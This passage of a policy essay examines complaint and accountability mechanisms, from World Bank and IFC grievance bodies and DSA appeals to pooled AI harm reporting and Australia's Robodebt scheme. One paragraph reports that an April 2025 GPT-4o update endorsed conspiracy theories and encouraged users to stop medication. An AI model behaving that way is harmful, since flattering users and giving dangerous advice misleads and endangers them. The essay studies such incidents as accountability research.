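The Bank created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear their complaints. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) followed in 1999 and covers IFC and a sister agency that insures investments. Despite its name, the CAO is a grievance mechanism, because the group it investigates pays for it. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which the group's Boards commissioned, describes how the two work:

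| Step | Inspection Panel | CAO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in | Stricter rules, and people must first have raised the problem with the Bank's managers | Simpler rules |
| Starting a case | The Panel recommends an investigation and the Board has to approve it. Only then can people choose mediation, which a separate office runs | The CAO can start a mediation or an investigation itself |
| Investigating | The Panel decides whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether this contributed to harm. It cannot recommend a remedy | The CAO investigates IFC's compliance with its policies, and can recommend a remedy |
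| Remedy | The Bank's managers write an action plan | IFC's managers write an action plan, or the parties sign a mediated agreement |
| Follow-up | The Panel can check the results only under certain conditions | The CAO monitors the plan or agreement |

Neither the World Bank's borrowers nor IFC's clients have to tell local people that these mechanisms exist.

The best figures on results cover many banks together. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms by the end of 2022. Accountability Counsel helps communities bring such complaints, so it has a stake in the subject. The paper's main analysis covers 1,796 closed complaints and counts 448 of them, about a quarter, as eligible. Only 255 led to a recorded promise of action, and 174 led to at least one promise that a bank or its client reportedly carried out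 in full.

Out of 100 complaints, roughly 25 were eligible, 14 led to a promise and 10 led to a completed promise. The last two figures are less certain because the study's totals don't quite match. It gives the share of eligible complaints with a completed promise as 31 percent in the summary and 43 percent in the main text.

Mechanisms reject most complaints at the eligibility stage. Of the complaints that complete an investigation or mediation, over 80 percent lead to at least one promise. Some of the rejected complaints presumably had nothing to do with the bank or its policies, so the high rejection rate doesn't mean that nine out of ten people with a good case got nothing. But Accountability Counsel doubts that the mechanisms apply their eligibility rules consistently and fairly.

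After complaints to the Inspection Panel, the Bank or its borrowers completed 284 of 412 promises, or 69 percent. The figure for the CAO was 277 of 553, or 50 percent. Much of the gap arises because 139 promises in CAO cases were still planned or in progress, compared with 25 in Panel cases. Excluding those, the rates are 73 percent for the Panel and 67 percent for the CAO.

The remaining gap may arise because the Panel's figures rest mostly on reports by the Bank's own managers. In Kenya, the Panel found faults in how the Olkaria geothermal project had resettled Maasai families. The managers later reported that they had completed every action in their plan, including providing five more houses for families the project had left out. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed resettling and that the new houses were inadequate.

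The two routes also lead to different kinds of remedy. Investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures and 21 of the 22 promises to change its policies. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash compensation and 9 of the 11 promises of housing. Mediation is therefore more likely to benefit the people who complain, and investigation those who come later. Several communities said protecting others was one of their main aims. An AI operator that offered only mediated settlements might compensate many people without examining its model.

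A bank can withdraw from a project that the affected people cannot leave. In one case over a hydropower project, the CAO judged IFC's response to its findings unsatisfactory but closed the case, partly because IFC no longer had money in the company. The Asian Development Bank cancelled a loan for a sewage plant in Pakistan after complaints about how the project took land, and then could no longer be pressed to repair the damage. An agency that switches off a faulty fraud model could similarly spare future claimants but leave earlier ones unpaid.

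The Task Force reached a more favourable judgment, finding the World Bank Group's mechanisms effective overall, though it thought the Panel's rules made access harder and arguably limited the Panel's contribution to remedy. It relied on interviews, earlier reviews and nine sample cases, and most of its criteria concerned procedure. Both judgments can be right, since a fair and professional investigation may still leave people without land. Most of the people Accountability Counsel interviewed said they would complain again, which the organisation attributed partly to the lack of alternatives.

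### Complaints by the million

Good investigations are expensive. The CAO has a yearly budget of about $15 million and 46 open cases, or roughly $330,000 per case. Online platforms use software to make decisions about huge numbers of posts and accounts, and they could not spend nearly that much on every complaint.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reserves careful review for a small selection of appeals. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, consists of academics, journalists and other public figures. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, the Board takes selected appeals and issues binding rulings on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. It also recommends changes to the rules for all users, but Meta may refuse these recommendations.

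The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records "implementation or progress" on 74 percent of the more than 300 recommendations the Board has made to Meta since January 2021. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 as a result of the Board's recommendations. The Board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented, a stricter test than the World Bank's managers face.

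But the 74 percent combines finished work with work that Meta has only started. A Meta appendix separates the two for the 89 recommendations the company tracked in the second half of 2025. Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on the other two. Of the 43 that concerned Meta's policies, only six were complete. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of that year, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), so the 89 presumably leave out many that it had finished earlier. They therefore don't show Meta's overall record.

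Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to offer every user a free internal procedure for challenging decisions about posts and accounts. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, people who reported illegal content can also use this procedure if the platform rejected their report.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million. No court or ombudsman could have corrected so many. People are more likely to contest a decision they think is mistaken, so the 30 percent does not measure how often platforms get decisions wrong overall.

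Platforms are not allowed to decide these complaints by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) records a question to the Commission in January about how it enforces this ban. The number of complaints explains the concern, since spending one minute on each of the 165 million would take about 2.75 million hours, or 800 people working full-time for two years. A large company could afford that, but a minute is little time to understand a joke in Slovenian or find out why software closed somebody's account.

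A successful complaint restores one post or account, but Article 20 does not require the platform to correct the software that made the mistake, although data from 50 million reversals would be very useful for doing so.

### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national authority. Hughes's *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) explains that the body must be "impartial and independent" and charge users little or nothing. Platforms must engage with it in good faith, and Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) discusses the practical difficulties of this. The body cannot impose a binding decision on platforms.

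Few people reach outside review. According to Pingen, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, about one for every 90,000 decisions that users contested internally.

Hughes runs one of the best-known bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as the platforms it covers. From November 2024 to August 2025 the centre received nearly 10,000 disputes, found about 3,300 to be within its scope, and issued about 1,500 decisions. More than three quarters of those decisions went against the platform, according to Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*.

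That overturn rate is far higher than the 30 percent in the platforms' own procedures, but the two are hard to compare. People who go to an outside body are a small and determined group. The centre also found for users by default when a platform did not supply the disputed content. If a platform sends nothing in 40 of 100 cases, it loses all 40. If it also loses 35 of the 60 cases that the centre can examine, its overall overturn rate is 75 percent, but the rate for the examined cases is only 58 percent.

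Cooperation was a particular problem with YouTube. The centre complained that YouTube was denying users meaningful access to outside review, and YouTube answered that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, used 2025 data from several outside bodies and also found that uneven participation and poor information-sharing by platforms limited what the bodies could do. Some of these researchers work for another of the bodies and so have a stake in the issue, but a reviewer clearly cannot say much about a post without seeing it.

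### Judging the organisation that pays

Critics doubt that anybody can fairly judge an organisation that pays their salary. Organisations try to address this with rules about funding and appointments. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back, and the trustees may not remove a member because of a ruling. But Meta helped choose the first members, and it decides whether to add money to the trust.

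The DSA requires Article 21 bodies to be financially independent of platforms and forbids linking their members' pay to the result of a case. Platforms still pay most of the fees, but users choose which body to go to, so a body that earns a fee per case might gain more by pleasing users than by pleasing platforms.

Appeals Centre Europe is a test of the critics' fear. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act* notes that the centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, whose money came from Meta. The centre still ruled against platforms most of the time. But its rulings don't bind platforms, which makes its independence easier for them to tolerate.

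The development banks are a harder test, because a finding against them can be costly. The Inspection Panel and the CAO report to Boards that represent member governments, not to the managers whose work they investigate. The Panel's founding resolution also barred its members from working for the Bank afterwards, so that none would be lenient towards a future employer.

In June 2026 the IFC's Board overruled the CAO in a case that began with a complaint about six Cambodian microfinance lenders. The CAO had found that the IFC failed to properly assess the risks to vulnerable borrowers when it invested in the lenders. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), the 18 complainants reported losing land and going short of food, and some families said that children had left school to help repay debts.

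IFC's managers did not deny that lending had been aggressive. According to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, they replied that the policies the CAO relied on did not apply to microfinance, so the investigation was outside the CAO's remit. The CAO disagreed, but the Board sided with the managers and declared that IFC had broken no policy. The Board approved a special action plan for the complainants, suspended the CAO's other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and barred new ones. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two campaigners call the decision unprecedented and report that the CAO's head resigned.

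The 18 complainants may therefore get some redress, but other borrowers with the same problem can no longer bring it to the CAO. The Board may have read the policy correctly, and someone has to decide what a policy covers. But the Board is also responsible for IFC's business, and a borrower who disagrees with its reading has no obvious place to appeal. The rules on reporting and appointments allowed the investigators to reach an unwelcome finding but did not require the Board to accept it.

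The CAO kept some influence after the decision. In July 2026, the Board approved an action plan after a CAO investigation of a hydropower project in Pakistan, according to the CAO.

In June the group's Boards approved a merger of the Panel, its mediation office and the CAO into one mechanism that will report to them. The Boards will also lead the recruitment of the mechanism's head. The World Bank (2026) promises that the new policy will follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning that existing protections should not become weaker. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) is sceptical of the Bank's claim that the merger will strengthen accountability, since most of the rules still have to be written.

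The banks have a selfish reason to keep a credible mechanism. The Task Force says the mechanisms help support the institutions' legal immunity, and the campaigners argue that without them the banks would have no legitimate claim to it. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, losing that immunity would be a penalty for ignoring complaints, although the Board evidently did not expect to lose it over the Cambodian case. Most companies that use AI models have no such immunity to protect.

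## The view that complaints should be pooled as evidence

Supporters of pooling complaints want someone to be responsible for looking for patterns in them. If nobody has to do this, a grievance mechanism can answer every complaint correctly and still miss the fault that caused them.

One complaint is weak evidence about a system, because any model that scores many people gets some of them wrong. A woman refused a loan cannot tell whether she was unlucky or whether the lender refuses people like her too often. Similarly, a patient who falls ill after a vaccination might have fallen ill anyway. American health agencies therefore collect reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and look for illnesses that are reported more often than expected. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to find out whether a system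 harms some groups more than others.

### Comparing reports with the people scored

The reports come from people who believe the system has harmed them, such as applicants who think a lender wrongly refused them. They give only enough detail, such as age, sex and race, for the scheme's administrator to place them in one or more groups, and they do not have to prove the harm.

The administrator also needs to know what share each group makes up of everyone the system could have harmed. For Rotterdam's fraud model, this comparison population would be everyone the model scored, not everyone living in the city.

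The administrator chooses a number β, and the test checks whether each group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. If a group makes up 10 percent of the people scored and β is 1.5, the test checks whether the group accounts for more than 15 percent of reports in the long run or only seems to because of chance.

When a model flags 15 percent of women and 10 percent of men, a claimants' group would need the results of nearly 1,400 people to detect the difference. If the office publishes that half the people scored are women, the group needs to hear only from flagged people, about 60 percent of whom would be women. A little under 200 reports would then give the same chance of detecting the difference, assuming that flagged women and men are equally likely to report.

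### Harm or readiness to report

That assumption matters, because a group can be over-represented for two reasons. It may suffer more harm, or its members may be readier to report. The two are related as follows:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative rate of harm × relative readiness to report

In symbols, *s*/*p* = *h* × *r*. Here *h* is the group's rate of harm and *r* is the number of reports it files per case of harm, each divided by the average. The equation holds because reports per person equal harms per person times reports per harm.

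Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the people scored and 20 percent of those who report, so *s*/*p* is 2. The same ratio can result from different rates of harm, depending on how readily the group reports. If it reports as readily as the average, its rate of harm is double the average. If it reports twice as readily, its rate of harm is average. If its members are afraid to complain and report only half as readily, their rate of harm is four times the average.

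The administrator therefore has to assume some limit on *r*. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group that is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. If no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, this group's rate of harm must be at least 1.4 times the average.

Readiness to report in this equation includes false reports, which a second calculation separates. Suppose 2 percent of all the people scored file a report, but 3 percent of one group do. If 4 percent of the group's harmed members and 2 percent of its unharmed members report, half the group must have been harmed. But if 3 percent of the unharmed members report, the group's reporting rate is consistent with no harm at all.

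### Testing while reports arrive

An administrator would like to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without waiting for a year's reports. But if she repeats an ordinary significance test after every new report, she will eventually get a false alarm. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 29 unrelated groups and a 10 percent risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 95 percent.

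Dai and colleagues try two solutions. The simpler one counts a group's reports and flags the group when they exceed its permitted share by a margin that accounts for repeated checks. It comes in an exact version and a faster, approximate one.

The other solution bets on each new report, against the claim that the group is not over-represented. For the group that makes up 10 percent of the people scored, with β at 1.5 and €1 to start, one possible bet multiplies the money by 1.85 if the next report comes from the group and by 0.85 if it does not. If the group files 15 percent of reports, the money stays the same on average, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. If the group files more than that, a bet of the right size makes the money grow, and the method adjusts the size as reports come in.

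A person who starts a fair game with €1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching €290. So if the administrator tests 29 groups and raises the alarm only at €290, the risk of any false alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the test runs. A false alarm here means flagging a group that was not over-represented. A group that was over-represented may still have suffered no extra harm.

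### Vaccines and mortgages

Covid vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Dai and colleagues checked how soon their tests would have detected the increase in the real VAERS reports from 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and used national vaccination figures for comparison. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Researchers confirmed the pattern only in later studies.

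The test had an advantage because Dai and colleagues set it to check for myocarditis. In 2021, doctors' accounts of individual patients first raised the suspicion.

The second experiment used 2019 records of about 183,000 people refused mortgages by three large American lenders. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints from these people, so Dai and colleagues simulated complaints in three ways. They tested 115 groups based on sex, race and age, and ran each simulation 100 times. The table gives the average results of the betting test.

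| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm in the first group flagged, relative to average | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm in the first group flagged, relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly people with healthy ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with the worst ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups the test flagged first had higher rates of harm, even when most reports came from people the lenders may have had good reason to refuse. With a higher β, the test flagged worse-affected groups but needed up to 25 times as many reports. The approximate counting test was faster but less reliable. In one setting, with β at 1.6 and reports mostly from people with the worst ratios, the first group it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the average rate of harm.

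The experiment's measure of harm is flawed because it can differ between groups that lenders treat alike. Suppose lenders refuse 10 percent of applicants with healthy ratios in every group, but 80 percent of one group and only 40 percent of another have healthy ratios. Then 8 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second count as harmed. Using only applicants with healthy ratios as the comparison population would avoid this.

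The method also detects problems only in groups that somebody has defined in advance. A test by age and sex might never show that people with common names, like Syed Ali in Telangana, were at risk. It would also miss an error that affected every group equally. To find such an error, an administrator would need to know how often the agency normally gets decisions wrong.

### Reports about general-purpose AI

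Chatbots and other general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can list all the possible harms beforehand. Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore propose a broader scheme in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). People report their experiences with one system, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an outside body, or an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that collects doctors' reports of mistakes by its note-taking software. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that does all of this for an AI system.

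Social media sometimes does part of this pooling. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Users had pooled these examples by liking and reposting them, but they are more likely to share faults that affect many people and make entertaining posts. Bad advice to a few hundred people about one disability benefit would probably not spread as widely.

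Researchers can also analyse posts that never spread. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses posts from a Reddit forum to track how ChatGPT affects its users. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship increased after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and someone monitoring the forum could have noticed this almost immediately. But researchers cannot tell from posts how common such use is.

Flaw disclosure by outsiders works differently. A researcher or user who finds a way to make a model break its safety rules tells the developer, who can try the same prompt, so one report may be enough to prove the flaw. Telling everyone who needs to know is harder, since the same prompt may work on several companies' models.

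*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. There was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, so anyone who wanted to warn all of them had to fill in a separate form for each.

FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, has six required fields. The first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and the answers determine the later questions. The reporter can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which protects the reporter but means that only the recipients can find patterns.

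Incident databases keep the reports they receive. Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors check the report and either open a new incident or add it to an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help them match reports to existing incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the monitor may split one event into several incidents, because it processes articles in four-day windows and newspapers often return to a story much later.

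These databases cannot support the kind of test Dai and colleagues ran, because one incident may be a single wrongful arrest or a scheme that harmed thousands, and there is no comparison population. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 39 percent of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed people during ordinary activities they could not avoid, such as crossing a border. That figure depends on which stories English-language newspapers cover and which of those a few people submit.

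Someone who submits an incident is also unlikely to get a reply from the company, let alone a corrected decision. The editors had marked 163 reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five were official responses from the developer or operator. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians or other people had said or done.

Sean McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies would share their own incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that companies are reluctant because people who sue them could obtain the records. He advises them to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn the incidents into engineering requirements. That might make the products safer, but it would leave affected people without evidence they could use.

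Other industries have faced the same conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold someone responsible for them, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. American aviation has a confidential scheme that shields people from some penalties if they report. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two purposes. A claimant who wants her money back needs the one that holds someone responsible.

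*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days in most cases. But companies can report only what they notice. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38 percent of incidents.

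### False and coordinated reports

A small campaign can distort a pool of reports. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the people scored and has filed 10 of 100 genuine reports. If somebody adds 12 false reports in its name, its share of the reports rises to 22 of 112, or almost 20 percent. False reports can also hide harm. If the group has filed 20 of 100 genuine reports, 100 false ones from other groups lower its share to 10 percent, the same as its share of the people scored.

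Coordinated reports may also be true. If a claimants' association persuades its members to report every wrong decision, and most members belong to one group, that group becomes more likely to report. The test may then flag the group even though its rate of harm is average.

Setting β higher allows for some of this, but the mortgage experiment shows how many more reports it can then take to find real harm. Checking a random sample of reports is more direct, and Dai and colleagues list it as an option in their later proposal, along with paying people only for reports that turn out to be right. An administrator could also ask for the decision's reference number, which would stop people who had never dealt with the agency from filing reports.

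Checks like these are harder if reports are anonymous. In a confidential scheme, the administrator knows who filed a report but the operator does not. This would protect people who fear retaliation and still allow someone to verify what they say.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, worry more about a flood of poor reports than about deliberate fraud. They would at first require developers to report only a narrow set of severe events, and would let other people report less serious harm voluntarily. This would keep the work manageable for a small agency. But people like Pepita Ceelie, whose investigation would hardly count as a severe event, would then depend on the voluntary channel.

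### Evidence without an obligation

Even a well-run pool of complaints is weak evidence about any one person's case. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 percent of people overall and 10 percent of one group. Pooled complaints could reveal that the model wrongly flags members of that group at twice the overall rate, which is a good reason to change the model. But it has not wrongly flagged the other 90 percent of the group, so a member who wants her own decision reversed still needs evidence about herself.

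Pooled complaints also don't oblige anyone to change the model. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos they reported, and people in non-English-speaking countries had the most trouble. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

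FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, achieved more. Dai and colleagues credit its figures with helping drivers to organise and influencing legislation. The pressure came from the drivers and legislators, because the figures could not exert any on their own.

Outside schemes like these often depend on grants, and some disappear, as a browser extension called UberCheats did. A developer that runs its own scheme has the money, the data and the power to fix faults, but it can also keep the results to itself. VAERS avoids both problems because public agencies run it, and one of them, the Food and Drug Administration, can act against unsafe products. An AI scheme would need a similar link to a regulator, or to somebody else who can penalize an operator for ignoring the findings.

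## The view that complaint channels can protect a harmful system

A complaint channel that cannot make an operator change anything may still be useful to the operator. People who might have gone to a newspaper fill in a form instead. The operator settles with the few who persist, so nobody tests the rule itself. The operator can also tell critics that anyone with a grievance is free to appeal. Sceptics conclude that a channel can keep a harmful system running for longer. This claim goes further than saying that channels often fail, because it means people would sometimes be better off without one.

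### Symbolic compliance

The theory behind this view comes largely from Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist who studied how employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers dealt with this by creating visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Symbolic compliance means adopting structures that look like obedience to the law, whether or not they change how the organisation treats people.

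In 1993 Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande published interviews with people who handled discrimination complaints inside large organisations. The handlers tended to treat complaints as signs of bad management or personality clashes, and to look for practical ways to calm things down. The employee might be content with the result even though nobody had decided whether the employer had discriminated.

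Edelman also found that judges came to accept such procedures as evidence that an employer was fair. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves in some harassment cases by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the worker had unreasonably failed to complain internally. Dahl and Knepper found evidence that workers keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, so this defence seems generous to employers.

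Edelman thought some of these structures had substance, because staff hired for show sometimes pushed for real change. The theory concerns procedures that organisations run themselves, whereas the channels in Robodebt included an independent tribunal and an ombudsman, so that case tests a stronger version of the theory.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt used a simple automated rule, not a trained AI model, to claim money back from people who had received Australian benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later established what had happened. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

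The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid them, compared the earnings people had declared with figures, often for a whole year, that their employers had given the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit.

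Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the system calculates that she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, and a 10 percent penalty brings this to A$5,720.

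Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, contacting the person and often the employer. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, using as little staff time as possible. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The savings depended on making people prove their past earnings, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to create debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

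Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculating payments would not change.

### Winning at the tribunal

In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By the new year, the media were widely reporting on people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debt from a debt collector. The Ombudsman received many complaints, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister and explained what was wrong with averaging.

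So the government had a correct diagnosis within about four months. Ministers responded by attacking the critics and insisting that nothing had changed. Holmes thought they should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but it continued for almost three more years. The complaints plainly contained enough information, and no channel had defused the public's anger.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could set a debt aside. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled on a debt of A$7,452. Carney held that the department had to prove a debt, and that an averaged income might justify further enquiries but was not proof.

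The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the emails that followed. A government lawyer advised against appealing, on a form stating that the case involved no error of law and no important legal principle. But when a similar ruling arrived that month, one official warned that leaving it uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By mid-April there were ten such rulings. According to a summary sent to the department's chief lawyer in May, the tribunal's higher tier "would not decide differently".

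The head of the department's appeals branch wrote in April that if the department was not appealing, it was accepting that the decisions were correct. She later admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

It suited the department to leave its losses at the tribunal's first tier unappealed. That tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, while an appeal to the second tier would have made the argument public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which tribunal members were not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which they accepted averaging. The Commission found that members had not considered the relevant law in those 114 decisions.

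The department therefore lost about four in five of these cases, roughly one defeat for every 880 people who eventually received refunds. The rulings were binding, which makes them effective voice in Frey and Schneider's sense, but each applied only to one person's debt. The department obtained other evidence where the tribunal told it to and continued to average everyone else's income.

The law required officials to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer important decisions to Social Services. Neither the law nor the agreement had much effect before 2018, because people harmed by a breach did not know that the other rulings existed.

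Lawyers outside the government had also seen the problem. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference that averaging was inconsistent with benefits law, and suggested that somebody test it in the Federal Court. Human Services had registered nine officers for the event, and one of them emailed a running commentary to the chief lawyer, who passed a summary to the head of the department's office that evening and noted that none of the criticisms were new.

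### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation on its own initiative in January 2017. Human Services paused the online system that month to make improvements.

Social Services needed to explain why it had dropped its earlier legal objection. An official telephoned an in-house lawyer, who later testified that the official had conveyed a business need for some legal justification. The lawyer then advised that the department could use averaging as a last resort. Social Services gave this advice to the Ombudsman but withheld the 2014 warning.

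When the Ombudsman's staff asked for the earlier advice, the department provided it, along with an explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found this explanation misleading because the original plan had already let people respond before they received a debt. In 2026, it concluded that Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who approved the explanation, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct. Wilson denied intending to mislead. The commission did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It also made a corruption finding against Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, for misleading Social Services in 2015.

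But the deception does not fully explain what the Ombudsman published. His draft report of March 2017 had an appendix in which his own staff described averaging correctly and concluded that the law did not authorise it. The appendix was missing from the published report, and the anti-corruption investigation found no explanation for its removal.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that his team was concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view", so he chose not to comment on robodebt's legality. He could have sought outside legal advice or left the doubts in the report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) also reports that Glenn later thought he should have referred the department to a tribunal.

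The report, published on 10 April 2017, criticised how the department had introduced the system but found the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. The imaginary woman's debt of A$5,200 is accurate in that sense too, because the department has only her income for the year.

The online system then resumed. Ministers and officials cited the report to rebut criticism from journalists, academics, opposition politicians and a Senate committee. The Royal Commission found that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the matter out of its follow-up report in 2019.

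This is the sceptics' best evidence, since ministers used an investigation prompted by justified complaints to defend the scheme against the people who had complained. It is less clear how much longer Robodebt lasted as a result. Ministers were already defending the scheme in January, before they had a report to cite, and might have carried on without one. But the report removed a reason to keep the online system switched off.

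### What ended the scheme

The government did not renew Carney's tribunal post in September 2017, though Holmes found too little evidence to conclude that it was trying to prevent scrutiny. Carney, by then free to speak publicly, published an article in 2018 on why averaging was illegal. That article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

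In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two clients' cases to the Federal Court. In the first, Madeleine Masterton's, Human Services could defend averaging before a judge or recalculate her debt to zero and hope that the case would end. It recalculated, giving up her debt to protect the rule. But on its lawyers' suggestion, the department also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, about averaging. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

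The second client, Deanna Amato, had supposedly received A$2,754 too much while studying in 2012. The department had sent its letters to an old address, and Carney (2019) recounts that she learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. The Solicitor-General's advice went against the government, and it conceded. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop basing debts solely on averaged income, and on 27 November the court made orders, agreed by both sides, that the decision to raise Amato's debt was wrong (Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019)).

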